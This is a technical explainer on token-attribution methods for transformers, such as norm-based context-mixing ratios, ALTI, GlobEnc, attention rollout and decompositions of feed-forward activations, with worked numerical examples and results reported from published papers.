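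Rushing and Nanda expected S to be larger than S′ because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it shortens the whole vector. They checked this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head contributed most. S/S′ was above 1 for 91 percent of these tokens when they swapped in the head's output from unrelated text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. They use "self-repair" for a network's general tendency to compensate for a missing part, and estimate that possibly 30 percent of it comes from the normalization scale alone. The same mechanism applies to the simplified normalization in Llama models, which also divides by a quantity that depends on the whole vector.

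Measuring importance by deletion can also change which tokens look important. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced a score called Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vectors to zero, keeps the attention weights, recomputes the rest of the layer and measures how much the output's direction changes. Each test sentence contained a masked word whose form depends on a cue word elsewhere, as "these" depends on "museums". BERT solved 96 percent of the examples, and Value Zeroing clearly showed it using the cue words, although the 2021 norms had suggested that it hardly used them.

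The frozen scale is only one possible reason for this disagreement. Value Zeroing also measures angles instead of lengths, and it covers the feed-forward network, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* gives as the main reason. The comparison may also have contributed, because it rescaled each method's scores to sum to 1 over the sentence. If the sum included the masked position, as the description suggests, the residual connection would have given that position most of the total under the norm-based method and left little for any cue word.

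### How much BERT mixes at each layer

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the context-mixing ratio for 32 models, including BERT in several sizes and RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and a different training recipe. They used the same 992 Wikipedia sequences as in 2020, this time with about 12 percent of the tokens masked. To see what each part of the block does to the ratio, they compared five ways of computing it. These are the averages in percent:

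| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-tiny | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Norms, attention only | 85.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with an assumed equal residual | 48.6 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 47.9 |
| Norms, with the residual | 22.3 | 19.1 | 37.8 | 19.6 |
| Norms, with the residual and normalization | 18.8 | 14.9 | 37.3 | 16.2 |

We can learn little about BERT from the first row, because perfectly even attention in a sequence of 122 tokens would put 99.2 percent of the weight on other tokens. Rollout, a method for combining layers, assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. The third row uses this assumption, so its value is half that of the first row and could never exceed 50 percent, whatever the model did.

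Measuring the residual connection instead of assuming its size makes by far the biggest difference, lowering the ratio for BERT-base from 85.2 to 22.3 percent. For the full block, the ratio is 18.8 percent, which means the own-token part is more than four times as long as the context part.

This finding held across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, where the full ratio averaged 17.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4. The ratio also stayed between 18.3 and 18.8 percent on four datasets whose average input length ranged from 21 to 122 tokens, while the weight-based ratio rose with length from 91.7 to 97.1 percent. The full ratio varies much more between individual tokens, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base on the Wikipedia data.

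Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the residual connection and the normalization "largely cancel" the mixing done by attention. For the residual connection, "dilute" would be a better word, since it adds a much longer vector to the attention output but leaves that output intact. The normalization has a small effect, lowering the ratio by 3.5 points in BERT-base, 0.5 in BERT-tiny and 0.1 in RoBERTa-large. Because the scale cancels, the reduction must come from centring and the gain. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute it to the gain.

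In BERT, a second normalization after the feed-forward network may undo even that small reduction. *GlobEnc* (2022) reports that the two normalizations counteract each other and recommends analysing them together. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) found that the second normalization also changes the balance between tokens through its gain, which tends to be small in the few coordinates where the feed-forward network's output is unusually large.

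### Why the attention output is so short

The ratio is much lower than 50 percent, even though the residual connection adds the two vectors with equal weight, because the attention output is much shorter than xᵢ. Kobayashi and colleagues offer two reasons for this difference in length.

One is that the value and output matrices shrink their input. To estimate by how much, they merged the heads into a single map f, on the rough assumption that all heads use the same attention weights. If the input is random with no preferred direction, the map changes its length by a factor of about

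    √( (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / d )

where σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of f, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Averaged over layers, the factor was 0.88 for BERT-base and 0.80 for BERT-large, but 1.86 for BERT-tiny, which also has the highest mixing ratio.

The other reason is that heads put much of their attention weight on tokens whose transformed vectors are short, such as the separator token, so the weighted sum is short too.

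The first reason doesn't hold for every model. In RoBERTa-base, the estimated factor is 1.30, so its matrices should lengthen a typical vector, yet its mixing ratio is lower than BERT-base's. Something else must keep its attention output short. Averaging may contribute, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when a head averages them, but the published figures don't separate this from the effect of the weights.

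### Masked words, common words and discarded attention

A low ratio makes sense given how BERT is trained. In the training text, 15 percent of the tokens are marked for prediction, and BERT has to guess the ones that a MASK token has replaced. But the great majority of tokens are ordinary words that already fit their context, and Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the model can do well on these by copying them.

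MASK tokens should have higher mixing ratios, since their own vectors carry no information about the missing word. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the ratio at MASK positions was 19 to 30 percent, against 15 to 20 percent overall. Masked positions also had relatively high ratios in the middle and later layers of the other models and on the other datasets. The difference is clearer when the analysis includes the residual connection and normalization than when it covers attention alone, which is some evidence that the wider analysis captures a real property of the model.

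The finding on word frequency is less secure. In BERT-base, the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio was −0.54, where rank 1 is the most common word. Common words such as "the" therefore take in more context, and rare words keep more of themselves. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with a standard trick in text processing, which is to give common words less weight when representing a sentence. But the correlation changes with the model's size:

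| Model | Correlation of frequency rank with mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| BERT-large | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | −0.54 |
| BERT-medium | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 0.24 |

Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that only the larger models have the capacity to learn this. The pattern fits, but the 25 retrained copies of BERT-base averaged only −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the original model looks like a rather strong case. Without the normalization, BERT-base gives −0.84, so the gain weakens the relationship considerably. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test RoBERTa because they could not reconstruct its training data to count the words.

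They also use the low ratio to explain why damaging a model's attention often has little effect on its performance. They cite Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, and Kovaleva and colleagues (2019), *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, which together found that many heads could be removed, or their learned patterns replaced by uniform attention, with almost no loss and sometimes a gain. Toneva and Wehbe (2019) found that uniform attention in BERT's early layers made its vectors better at predicting human brain activity. If attention supplies less than a fifth of each block's output by length, changing it should change the output less than one would expect from a heat map of weights.

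This is plausible, but the ratio can't be the whole explanation. A short vector can determine a prediction if it points in a direction that later layers are sensitive to, as the contributions at MASK positions presumably do. Uniform attention also still brings in context, though from different tokens, so a model that performs well with it may still need context.

### From one layer to twelve

With a ratio of 18.8 percent, BERT's vectors would stay mostly about their own words if the network had only one layer. But as a very rough estimate, if each block keeps 81.2 percent of what it receives at the same position and these shares multiply, the direct path from a word to its own final vector would carry only 0.812¹², or about 8 percent, after 12 layers.

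The same arithmetic reverses the comparison between models. BERT-large has the lowest ratio per layer, but with 24 layers it would keep only about 2 percent, while the two-layer BERT-tiny would keep 39 percent despite its much higher ratio. These figures only illustrate how quickly small amounts of mixing add up. They aren't real measurements, because norms aren't true shares, the calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks, and a word's information can leave its position and return later from another one.

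Brunner and colleagues had instead used gradients to measure mixing across all of BERT-base. For each hidden vector, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token, then divided the gradient norm for the token at the same position by the sum of the norms for all tokens. That token's median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last.

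The last figure is close to the rough estimate of 8 percent, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two methods already give very different results after one layer. Part of the difference arises because Brunner and colleagues add up a separate norm for each token, while the mixing ratio adds the context vectors first and then takes one norm. For example, if an own-token vector has length 1 and 57 context vectors each have length 0.1, all at right angles to one another, the context makes up 85 percent of the total when the norms are taken separately and 43 percent when the vectors are added first. The gradients also cover the feed-forward network and the effect of each token on the attention weights, and they don't account for the lengths of the input vectors.

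The original word can remain identifiable despite heavy mixing. In the same experiments, a token's own input was still the largest single contributor to about 70 percent of the vectors in the last two layers. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover each input vector from its final vector. For 93 percent of tokens, the input vector in the sentence closest to the map's output was the correct one.

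Kobayashi and colleagues cite this second result as consistent with their low ratios, since they think BERT mixes in context gradually. The result would also be consistent with much higher ratios, because a linear map can recover a word from a small part of a vector if BERT stores the word's identity there in a regular way.

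## Scoring the pieces and following them across layers

To trace a word through all twelve layers of BERT, an analyst first has to turn each contribution vector into a number. This gives each layer a contribution matrix, whose entry in row i and column j scores how much position j contributes to position i. The analyst then has to combine the twelve matrices into one. Both steps discard information, and the methods of 2020 to 2022 differ mainly in how they turn vectors into numbers.

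### Three ways to score a piece

Let tᵢⱼ be the part of the attention block's output uᵢ that comes from position j. For another token this is g(cᵢⱼ), and for the token itself it is g(xᵢ) + g(cᵢᵢ). Kobayashi and colleagues score each piece by its ordinary length, which is also called the L2 norm. Dividing by the total turns the norms into shares:

    norm share of j = ‖tᵢⱼ‖₂ / Σₖ ‖tᵢₖ‖₂

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced the norm with a measure of how close each piece lies to the whole output. Their method is ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It uses the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the coordinates without squaring them:

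    pᵢⱼ = max( 0, ‖uᵢ‖₁ − ‖uᵢ − tᵢⱼ‖₁ )
    Cᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pᵢₖ

‖uᵢ‖₁ is the distance from the output to the zero vector, so a piece scores above zero only if it is closer to the output than the zero vector is. The second line makes each row of the contribution matrix C sum to 1.

A third score comes from Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*. They wanted a number that reflects both the size of a piece and whether it points the same way as the total, and chose a normalized dot product. With e for the whole vector and t for one piece:

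    μ(e, t) = (e · t) / ‖e‖₂²

This score can be negative. The scores of all the pieces, including any bias terms, add up to (e · e) / ‖e‖₂² = 1, because dot products distribute over sums. Mickus and colleagues used this score to compare BERT's components, but the formula works for any sum of vectors.

The three scores can disagree completely. Suppose that three pieces add up to the output (2, 2):

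| Piece | Norm share | ALTI | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 44% | 0% | 1.25 |
| (−4, 0) | 36% | 0% | −1.00 |
| (1, 2) | 20% | 100% | 0.75 |

Ranking by norm puts the two longest vectors first, although they nearly cancel and sum to only (1, 0). The norm share is a reasonable measure of how much each token contributes to the sum, regardless of how much of it cancels.

ALTI scores each piece as the output's L1 length minus the piece's L1 distance from the output, with negative scores set to zero. Here the length is 4 and the distances are 5, 8 and 1, so only the third piece, the closest to the output, gets any credit. The piece (−4, 0) gets none because it points the wrong way. The piece (5, 0) gets none because it overshoots the output's first coordinate, which is 2, and 5 is further from 2 than 0 is.

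Measured by μ, the first piece contributes 125 percent of the output's length in the output's direction, the second subtracts 100 percent, and the third adds 75 percent. μ is the only one of the three scores that shows when a piece opposes the output.

The μ score is also the only one that doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the pieces. BERT splits rare words into several tokens, so an analyst often has to combine scores. If (5, 0) and (−4, 0) belong to the same word, their sum is (1, 0). The μ score of this combined vector is 0.25, which equals the sum of the two separate scores, 1.25 and −1.00. The ALTI score, however, rises from zero for each separate vector to 25 percent for the combined one, and the norm share falls from a total of 80 percent to 31 percent.

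ALTI and μ are more closely related than the example suggests. In each coordinate, a piece's absolute value is added to ALTI's raw score if the piece has the same sign as the output and doesn't overshoot it, and subtracted if the piece has the opposite sign. So when no coordinate overshoots, the raw score is the dot product of the piece with the signs of the output's coordinates, whereas μ uses the coordinates themselves. Most context tokens in BERT contribute small vectors, so overshooting should be uncommon for them. The two scores then differ because μ gives large coordinates more weight and ALTI replaces negative totals with zero.

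### Why ALTI dropped the norm

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning the L2 norm. The first is that the pieces tᵢⱼ point in different directions, so a long piece can point across the output or against it. Comparing lengths would be enough if the pieces all pointed the same way, because they would then add up like ordinary numbers. The vectors that models like BERT compute for different tokens are closer to this case. They tend to be anisotropic, which means that they point in similar directions, and two random ones often have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ferrando and colleagues tested the pieces on 500 samples from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labelled as positive or negative, and found them much more spread out than the outputs. In the first layers, the pieces pointed almost evenly in all directions.

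The other reason is that an L2 norm squares each coordinate, and several earlier studies had found that a few coordinates take disproportionately large values. Suppose that one of a vector's 768 coordinates is 20 and each of the rest is 1 or −1. The large coordinate accounts for 34 percent of the squared L2 norm, but only 2.5 percent of the L1 norm. The L1 distance in ALTI's formula therefore keeps such coordinates from dominating the score. The dot product μ does not limit their influence in this way. If e were the vector just described, its largest coordinate would account for 34 percent of the total score.

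To test the two changes separately, Ferrando and colleagues built a version of ALTI that uses L2 distances, and compared both versions with the norms. They combined the layers in the same way each time and measured comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after deleting the tokens that a method ranks highest. A larger drop is better:

| Model and task | Norms | ALTI with L2 | ALTI with L1 |
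|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.332 |
| BERT, verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and the agreement task is to predict whether a masked verb is singular or plural.

For BERT on SST-2, switching from length to proximity more than doubles the score, while switching from L2 to L1 adds only 0.017. The L1 distance helps RoBERTa and DistilBERT more, and on the agreement task it makes no real difference for BERT. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that BERT gains less because its vectors are less anisotropic. The experiment supports the argument about direction much better than the one about outlying coordinates. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of direction, because the proximity score also sets many tokens to zero, which could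 explain part of the gain.

The norms may also understate a token's own contribution. In the earlier example with 57 short context vectors, the token's own share is only 15 percent by norms, but 69 percent by ALTI's score with L2 distances and 64 percent by μ, because each context vector is almost at right angles to the sum. The difference grows quickly over several layers because these shares multiply.

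### Rollout

The standard way to combine the layers is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). They designed it for raw attention weights, before anyone had used contribution vectors for this purpose.

Their derivation starts from the residual connection. If V is the matrix of all token vectors and A is the matrix of attention weights, averaged over the heads, they describe a layer as

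    V′ = V + A V = (A + I) V

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for each token's copy of itself. The rows of A + I add up to 2, so they halve them:

    Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Each entry of Â is supposed to be the proportion of one position's vector that comes from another position in the layer below. To find out how much of an input token reaches a position several layers up, one multiplies the proportions along each path between them and adds up the paths. Matrix multiplication does exactly this, so the rollout to layer L is

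    R = Âᴸ · … · Â² · Â¹

As an example, take two tokens and two layers, with these invented values of Â:

| Row | Share from "cat" | Share from "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "cat" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, "sat" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, "sat" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The word "cat" can reach the second-layer vector of "sat" in two ways. It can stay in its own position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or move in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Its rollout score is the sum, 0.48. The second layer's scores alone give it 0.2, because they show only how much comes from the position of "cat" and not how much of "cat" is already in the vector at "sat".

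Rollout would be exact if attention only averaged the untransformed token vectors and the network did nothing else. In a real model, each head first applies f, which changes a vector's length and direction, and a feed-forward network follows. Rollout also assumes an equal split between A and I, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls unjustified. For BERT-base, the measured context-mixing ratio was 18.8 percent, rather than the roughly 50 percent that an equal split implies.

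Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Averaged over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout.

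This is a large improvement for the last layer, but the raw weights of the first layer already reached 0.69. On this task, an analyst could have done almost as well by looking only at the first layer. The evidence from a pretrained model is weaker. For a DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2, the last layer's correlations with gradients on 100 sentences were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because approximating information flow with attention weights requires many simplifying assumptions.

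They also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest possible flow from an input token to a later position. A path's capacity is that of its narrowest pipe, instead of the product of all its weights. Attention flow did as well as rollout in the last layer and better in some earlier ones, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. ALTI and GlobEnc both build on rollout.

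In a decoder that predicts the next token, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so early tokens collect more paths. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalizing for this before applying either method.

Rollout with fixed halves is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies the same formula to an image classifier whose tokens are image patches. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a summary of how attention spreads information, not as an exact account of how the model's vectors change.

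### Contribution matrices instead of attention weights

ALTI keeps the matrix product and replaces each Â with the contribution matrix C from its proximity score:

    R = Cᴸ · … · C² · C¹

It doesn't need to add 0.5 I, because the token's own piece tᵢᵢ already includes the residual connection at its measured size. For a classifier that predicts from the CLS token's final vector, the CLS row of R gives one score per input token. For the agreement task, Ferrando and colleagues use the masked verb's row.

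*GlobEnc*, which appeared at about the same time, also applies rollout to measured contributions. It keeps the L2 norm as its score but covers more of the layer. GlobEnc also passes each piece tᵢⱼ through the second residual connection and second normalization, which follow the feed-forward network:

    t′ᵢⱼ = ( (tᵢⱼ − μ(tᵢⱼ)) / σ(uᵢ + FFN(uᵢ)) ) ⊙ γ₂

Here μ( ) is again the mean of the coordinates, and γ₂ is the gain of the second normalization. The numerator omits the feed-forward network's output, because the activation function prevents it from being split into one term per token. The network affects the result only through σ. At a given position, σ is the same for every token, so the network can't change which token contributes most. At most, it can change how much one position counts relative to another when rollout combines the layers.

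The experiments in *GlobEnc* show what each part of the construction adds. They compare the rollout scores with a gradient-based score, the gradient of the correct class's output multiplied by the input embedding. These are the average rank correlations for a BERT classifier on SST-2:

| Matrix used in each layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed halves | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 |
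| Norms, attention only | 0.44 |
| Norms, fixed halves | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 |
| Norms, measured residual and first normalization | −0.21 |
| Norms, measured residual and both normalizations | 0.77 |

Measuring the residual connection instead of assuming its size raises the correlation with the gradient scores by 0.25 when the method uses norms and by 0.43 when it uses attention weights. The other two datasets, on logical inference and hate speech, show the same pattern. Rollout also raises the correlation between GlobEnc's last-layer norms and the gradient scores, from 0.41 to 0.77. These comparisons treat gradient scores as the standard, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* questions because different gradient methods give different results.

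The most surprising row is the second to last, in which including the first normalization ruins the result. *GlobEnc* attributes this to the gains of the two normalizations, which are extreme in a few coordinates. Where one normalization has an unusually large gain, the other tends to have an unusually small one, so an analysis that includes only the first keeps a distortion that the second would partly remove.

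ALTI leaves out the second normalization and still does well. When Ferrando and colleagues added it, the effect was negligible across ten BERT models trained from different random seeds. The two results are compatible if the damage comes from a few extreme coordinates, since these dominate an L2 norm but not an L1 distance. This would further support Ferrando and colleagues' second reason, but neither group tested the explanation directly. ALTI's L2 version would be the natural test, because it uses squares but also compares each piece with an output that has the same extreme coordinates.

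The choice of score seems to matter more than the second normalization. In Ferrando and colleagues' test on SST-2 with BERT, GlobEnc has a comprehensiveness of 0.174, somewhat better than the 0.134 for norms without the second normalization but well below the 0.300 for proximity scores with L2 distances.

Both methods depend heavily on rollout. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* examined the scores of single layers and found that neither GlobEnc nor ALTI was good at identifying the word that determined the correct form of a masked word. One reason may be that the vector at a position already contains context from earlier layers. A single-layer score attributes all of this context to the position itself, and only rollout's matrix product traces it to the words it came from.

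### Source and target in translation

ALTI works on a single stack of layers, such as BERT. In a translation model, each prediction also depends on the target prefix, the part of the translation the decoder has already produced. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, which extends the method to such models.

In each decoder layer, one attention block attends to the target prefix, and then the cross-attention block attends to the encoder's output. The cross-attention block's output is the sum of one piece per source position and a residual piece, which carries everything the first block collected from the prefix. ALTI+ scores each piece by proximity, then divides the residual's score among the prefix words in proportion to their scores in the first block. For example, if two source words score 0.2 and 0.1, the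 residual scores 0.7, and two earlier target words contributed 40 and 60 percent of the first block's output, the row for this layer is 0.2, 0.1, 0.28 and 0.42.

To combine the layers, let E be the matrix of scores for the encoder's outputs in a decoder layer, D the matrix of scores for the target positions, and C_enc the product of all the encoder's contribution matrices. The scores of the source words, S, and of the target words, T, after layer l are

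    Sˡ = Dˡ Sˡ⁻¹ + Eˡ C_enc
    Tˡ = Dˡ Tˡ⁻¹

with S¹ = E¹ C_enc and T¹ = D¹. The first equation has two terms because source information can arrive either from the encoder in this layer or from a target position that picked it up in an earlier layer. Each row of S and T together adds up to 1, so the total of the S scores gives the share of the source sentence in one predicted word. Gradient methods had covered the target prefix before, but without measuring the relative contributions of the two sides.

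Ferrando and colleagues evaluated the scores on the German–English word alignments that Kobayashi and colleagues had used. They took the fifth of six decoder layers, because earlier work had found that the second-to-last layer tends to learn the alignment. These are the alignment error rates in percent, averaged over five seeds:

| Score | AER |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Norms, attention only | 41.4 |
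| Norms, with residual and normalization | 42.5 |
| ALTI's proximity score | 38.8 |

The proximity score performs best of the four, beating the best norm-based score by 2.6 points, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.4 between seeds. This comparison tests the score within one cross-attention block, so it gives no evidence about the multiplication across layers.

The main findings of ALTI+ concern the balance between source and target. Translation models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text unrelated to the source. Ferrando and colleagues provoked this by adding an "unknown" token to the target prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the original translation was reasonably close to the reference and the new one had almost nothing in common with it. In these cases, the source's contribution fell sharply, as expected of a method that measures reliance on the source.

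Ferrando and colleagues then applied the method to M2M, a model that translates between 100 languages. The source contributed much less when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data, than when it translated from those languages into English. They suggest that an unfamiliar language in the target prefix acts like the disturbance in their hallucination experiment, but say this needs further research.

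ALTI+ also adds to the evidence that a model attends to the end-of-sentence token when it uses little information from the source. In almost every layer, the attention this token receives in the cross-attention block has a high positive correlation with the residual's contribution.

In the encoder, 41 percent of a final vector's score came from the input token at the same position, and in M2M over 47 percent did, despite its 12 encoder layers. Brunner and colleagues had used gradients to estimate this share at about 11 percent after BERT's last layer. Because both the models and the scoring methods differ, these figures don't show that translation encoders mix their inputs four times less than BERT does. As the example with 57 context vectors shows, a proximity score can attribute several times as much of a vector to its own token as a method that adds up separate norms.

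### Paths that cancel

Rollout misses cancellation between paths, and a better score can't fix this. A contribution matrix has one number for each pair of positions, and in the methods described so far that number is never negative. Rollout therefore adds the scores of two paths even when they carry opposite vectors from the same word to the same position and the vectors cancel.

A small example without normalization or feed-forward networks shows how this happens. After the first layer, three positions have these vectors:

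    P: (1, 0, 0, 0.5)
    Q: (0, 1, 0, 0.5)
    R: (0, 0, 1, 0)

The fourth coordinate of P and of Q came from another token, A, and everything else came from the token at the position itself. In the second layer, position R keeps its own vector. One head adds a copy of P's vector to it, and another head subtracts a copy of Q's vector. (Attention weights are always positive, but a head's value and output matrices can reverse the sign.) The result is

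    (0, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 0.5) − (0, 1, 0, 0.5) = (1, −1, 1, 0)

Nothing from A remains, because 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The other three tokens each contribute one coordinate of the same size, so all three scores would give each of them a third if the analyst applied them to the vectors that actually arrived. Applying the same scores layer by layer and then multiplying gives different answers, in percent:

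| Token | Correct share | Norms with rollout | ALTI | μ with rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| P | 33 | 23 | 17 | 27 |
| Q | 33 | 23 | 17 | 27 |
| R | 33 | 31 | 50 | 33 |

In ALTI, for instance, A accounts for a third of P's vector and a third of Q's, and P and Q each account for a quarter of the output. Rollout adds the two paths, 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3, which gives A a score of 1/6. A has no influence on the output, yet it gets the same score as each of the two tokens that determine most of it.

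The last column shows that allowing negative scores isn't enough to reveal the cancellation. The sign of μ shows whether a piece points the same way as the vector it belongs to. A's piece points the same way as P's vector, and P's piece points the same way as the output, so every number along both paths is positive. An analyst would have to compare A's two vectors in the second layer to see the cancellation, but by then rollout has reduced them to numbers.

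Rollout fails in a similar way when a head uses only part of a vector. If the second layer copied just the first three coordinates of P and ignored Q, A would again contribute nothing. Rollout would still give A a third of whatever P received, because it scales all contributions to a vector equally.

How much this matters depends on how often contributions cancel in real models. *Through the Looking Glass*, a preprint by Oskin (2026), suggests that they cancel a great deal. It splits the logit of the predicted token among individual feed-forward units and attention channels in 18 language models. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. In one model of GPT-2's size, about a dozen earlier components accounted for 90 percent of a typical unit's input if contributions of opposite sign could offset each other, but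 it took many thousands if only absolute values counted. These contributions come from components rather than input words, so they don't measure the error in ALTI or GlobEnc, but they make it unlikely that cancellation is rare.

In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) call the use of rollout the most important weakness of both methods, one of which (GlobEnc) was their own. They argue that a contribution vector describes an effect in many dimensions, so reducing it to one number before the next layer inevitably loses information. Later papers have repeated the point, including *FrugalPrompt* (2025), which scores the tokens of a prompt to shorten it.

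Non-negative scores also can't show that a word counts against a prediction. In a negative review that praises the food, the praise and the complaints can both get high scores. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that rollout gives the same result for an input whichever class the analyst wants to explain. The paper's alternative uses gradients to make the scores depend on the class, but it also keeps only the positive values.

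An analyst can avoid the problem by carrying the vectors from layer to layer and scoring them only at the end. In the example, A's two vectors would then cancel when added in the second layer. For attention and normalization, this requires only the frozen quantities that ALTI and GlobEnc already use. The obstacle is the feed-forward network, which ALTI omits and GlobEnc includes only as a change of scale.

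## Carrying contributions through the feed-forward network

Whoever carries whole vectors from layer to layer has to get them through the feed-forward network, which holds about two-thirds of a typical layer's parameters. Most of this network is easy to split. Its first matrix turns each token's piece of uᵢ into a piece of a longer hidden vector, its second matrix turns the hidden pieces into pieces of the output, and both operations distribute over sums. Between the two matrices, the activation function g acts on the total in each hidden coordinate, the pre-activation:

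    s = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ + bias

The output g(s) depends on the total alone, so nothing in the computation settles how to divide it among the pieces.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, but it can still change the relative contributions of the tokens already mixed into that position. Suppose two hidden units with a ReLU receive the pieces (1, −4) from "cat" and (3, 1) from "sat". The totals are 4 and −3, so ReLU keeps the first and replaces the second with zero. Before the activation, the piece from "cat" has the larger norm, 4.1 against 3.2. Afterwards, if each piece in the active unit keeps its value, "cat" contributes 1 and "sat" contributes 3. An analysis that skips the network would miss this reversal. The second unit is off only because of "cat", and it is not obvious whether "cat" should get any credit for that.

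### Replacing the network with one matrix

The difficulty would disappear if the trained feed-forward network behaved almost linearly. This is possible in principle because GELU, BERT's activation function, is close to a straight line for large positive inputs. Mickus and colleagues tested whether BERT-base behaves this way, using 10,000 English sentences (almost 900,000 tokens) from the proceedings of the European Parliament. For each layer, they standardized the feed-forward network's inputs and outputs, then fitted the linear map that best predicts the outputs from the inputs.

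The map left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Mickus and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT actively uses the nonlinearity, and say the feed-forward term is the only obstacle to a complete linear decomposition.

The test rules out one fixed matrix for all inputs, but not a different matrix for each input, which is what the 2023 methods use. They run the model, read each hidden unit's pre-activation, and use it to choose a multiplier for that unit in that sentence.

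### Several exact splits of one number

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If a hidden unit's pre-activation is 1, the sum of the pieces 3 and −2, its output is 0.84.

ALTI ignores the feed-forward network, and GlobEnc keeps only its effect on the normalization scale, so neither method splits the 0.84 into pieces. In a footnote, Mickus and colleagues mention the simple alternative of passing the pieces through unchanged and putting the difference in a separate offset, which is −0.16 here. The pieces and the offset always sum to the output, but this split is not very informative. If a ReLU unit is switched off, for example, the pieces would still appear at full size, with an offset to cancel them.

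A more useful choice is a straight line through the origin and the operating point (s, g(s)). Multiplying each piece by the line's slope, g(s)/s, leaves no remainder. For GELU, the slope is Φ(s).

Another choice is the tangent at s. Its slope g′(s) shows how the output responds to a small change, but the tangent usually does not pass through the origin, so the analyst has to assign its intercept, g(s) − s·g′(s), to a bias term. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses the tangent.

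Integrated gradients avoid picking one slope. They start from a baseline in which every piece is zero, grow all the pieces together to their actual size, and average the slope along the way:

    contribution of piece j = sⱼ · ∫₀¹ g′(t·s) dt

A piece's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change it makes to the output when the pieces are added one at a time in every possible order. Adding 3 first raises the output from 0 to 3.00, and adding 3 after −2 raises the output from −0.05 to 0.84. The Shapley value of 3 is the average of these two increases, 1.94.

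| Method | Piece 3 | Piece −2 | Left over | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pieces with an offset | 3.00 | −2.00 | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| Line through the origin | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Tangent | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Shapley values | 1.94 | −1.10 | 0 | 0.84 |

The terms in every row add up exactly to the output. The second and fourth rows agree because g(0) = 0, so the average slope between 0 and s, (g(s) − g(0))/s, equals g(s)/s. Integrated gradients from zero therefore give the line through the origin for any activation function whose output at zero is zero.

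The tangent and the line through the origin can give the same piece contributions of opposite sign. If the pieces are 2 and −3, the pre-activation is −1, where GELU slopes slightly downwards. The line through the origin gives the piece 2 a contribution of +0.32, and the tangent gives it −0.17. Both are defensible. The output at −1 is a small negative number, and along the line through the origin the positive piece offsets part of the negative piece's contribution to it. The tangent reflects the fact that increasing the positive piece slightly would lower the output.

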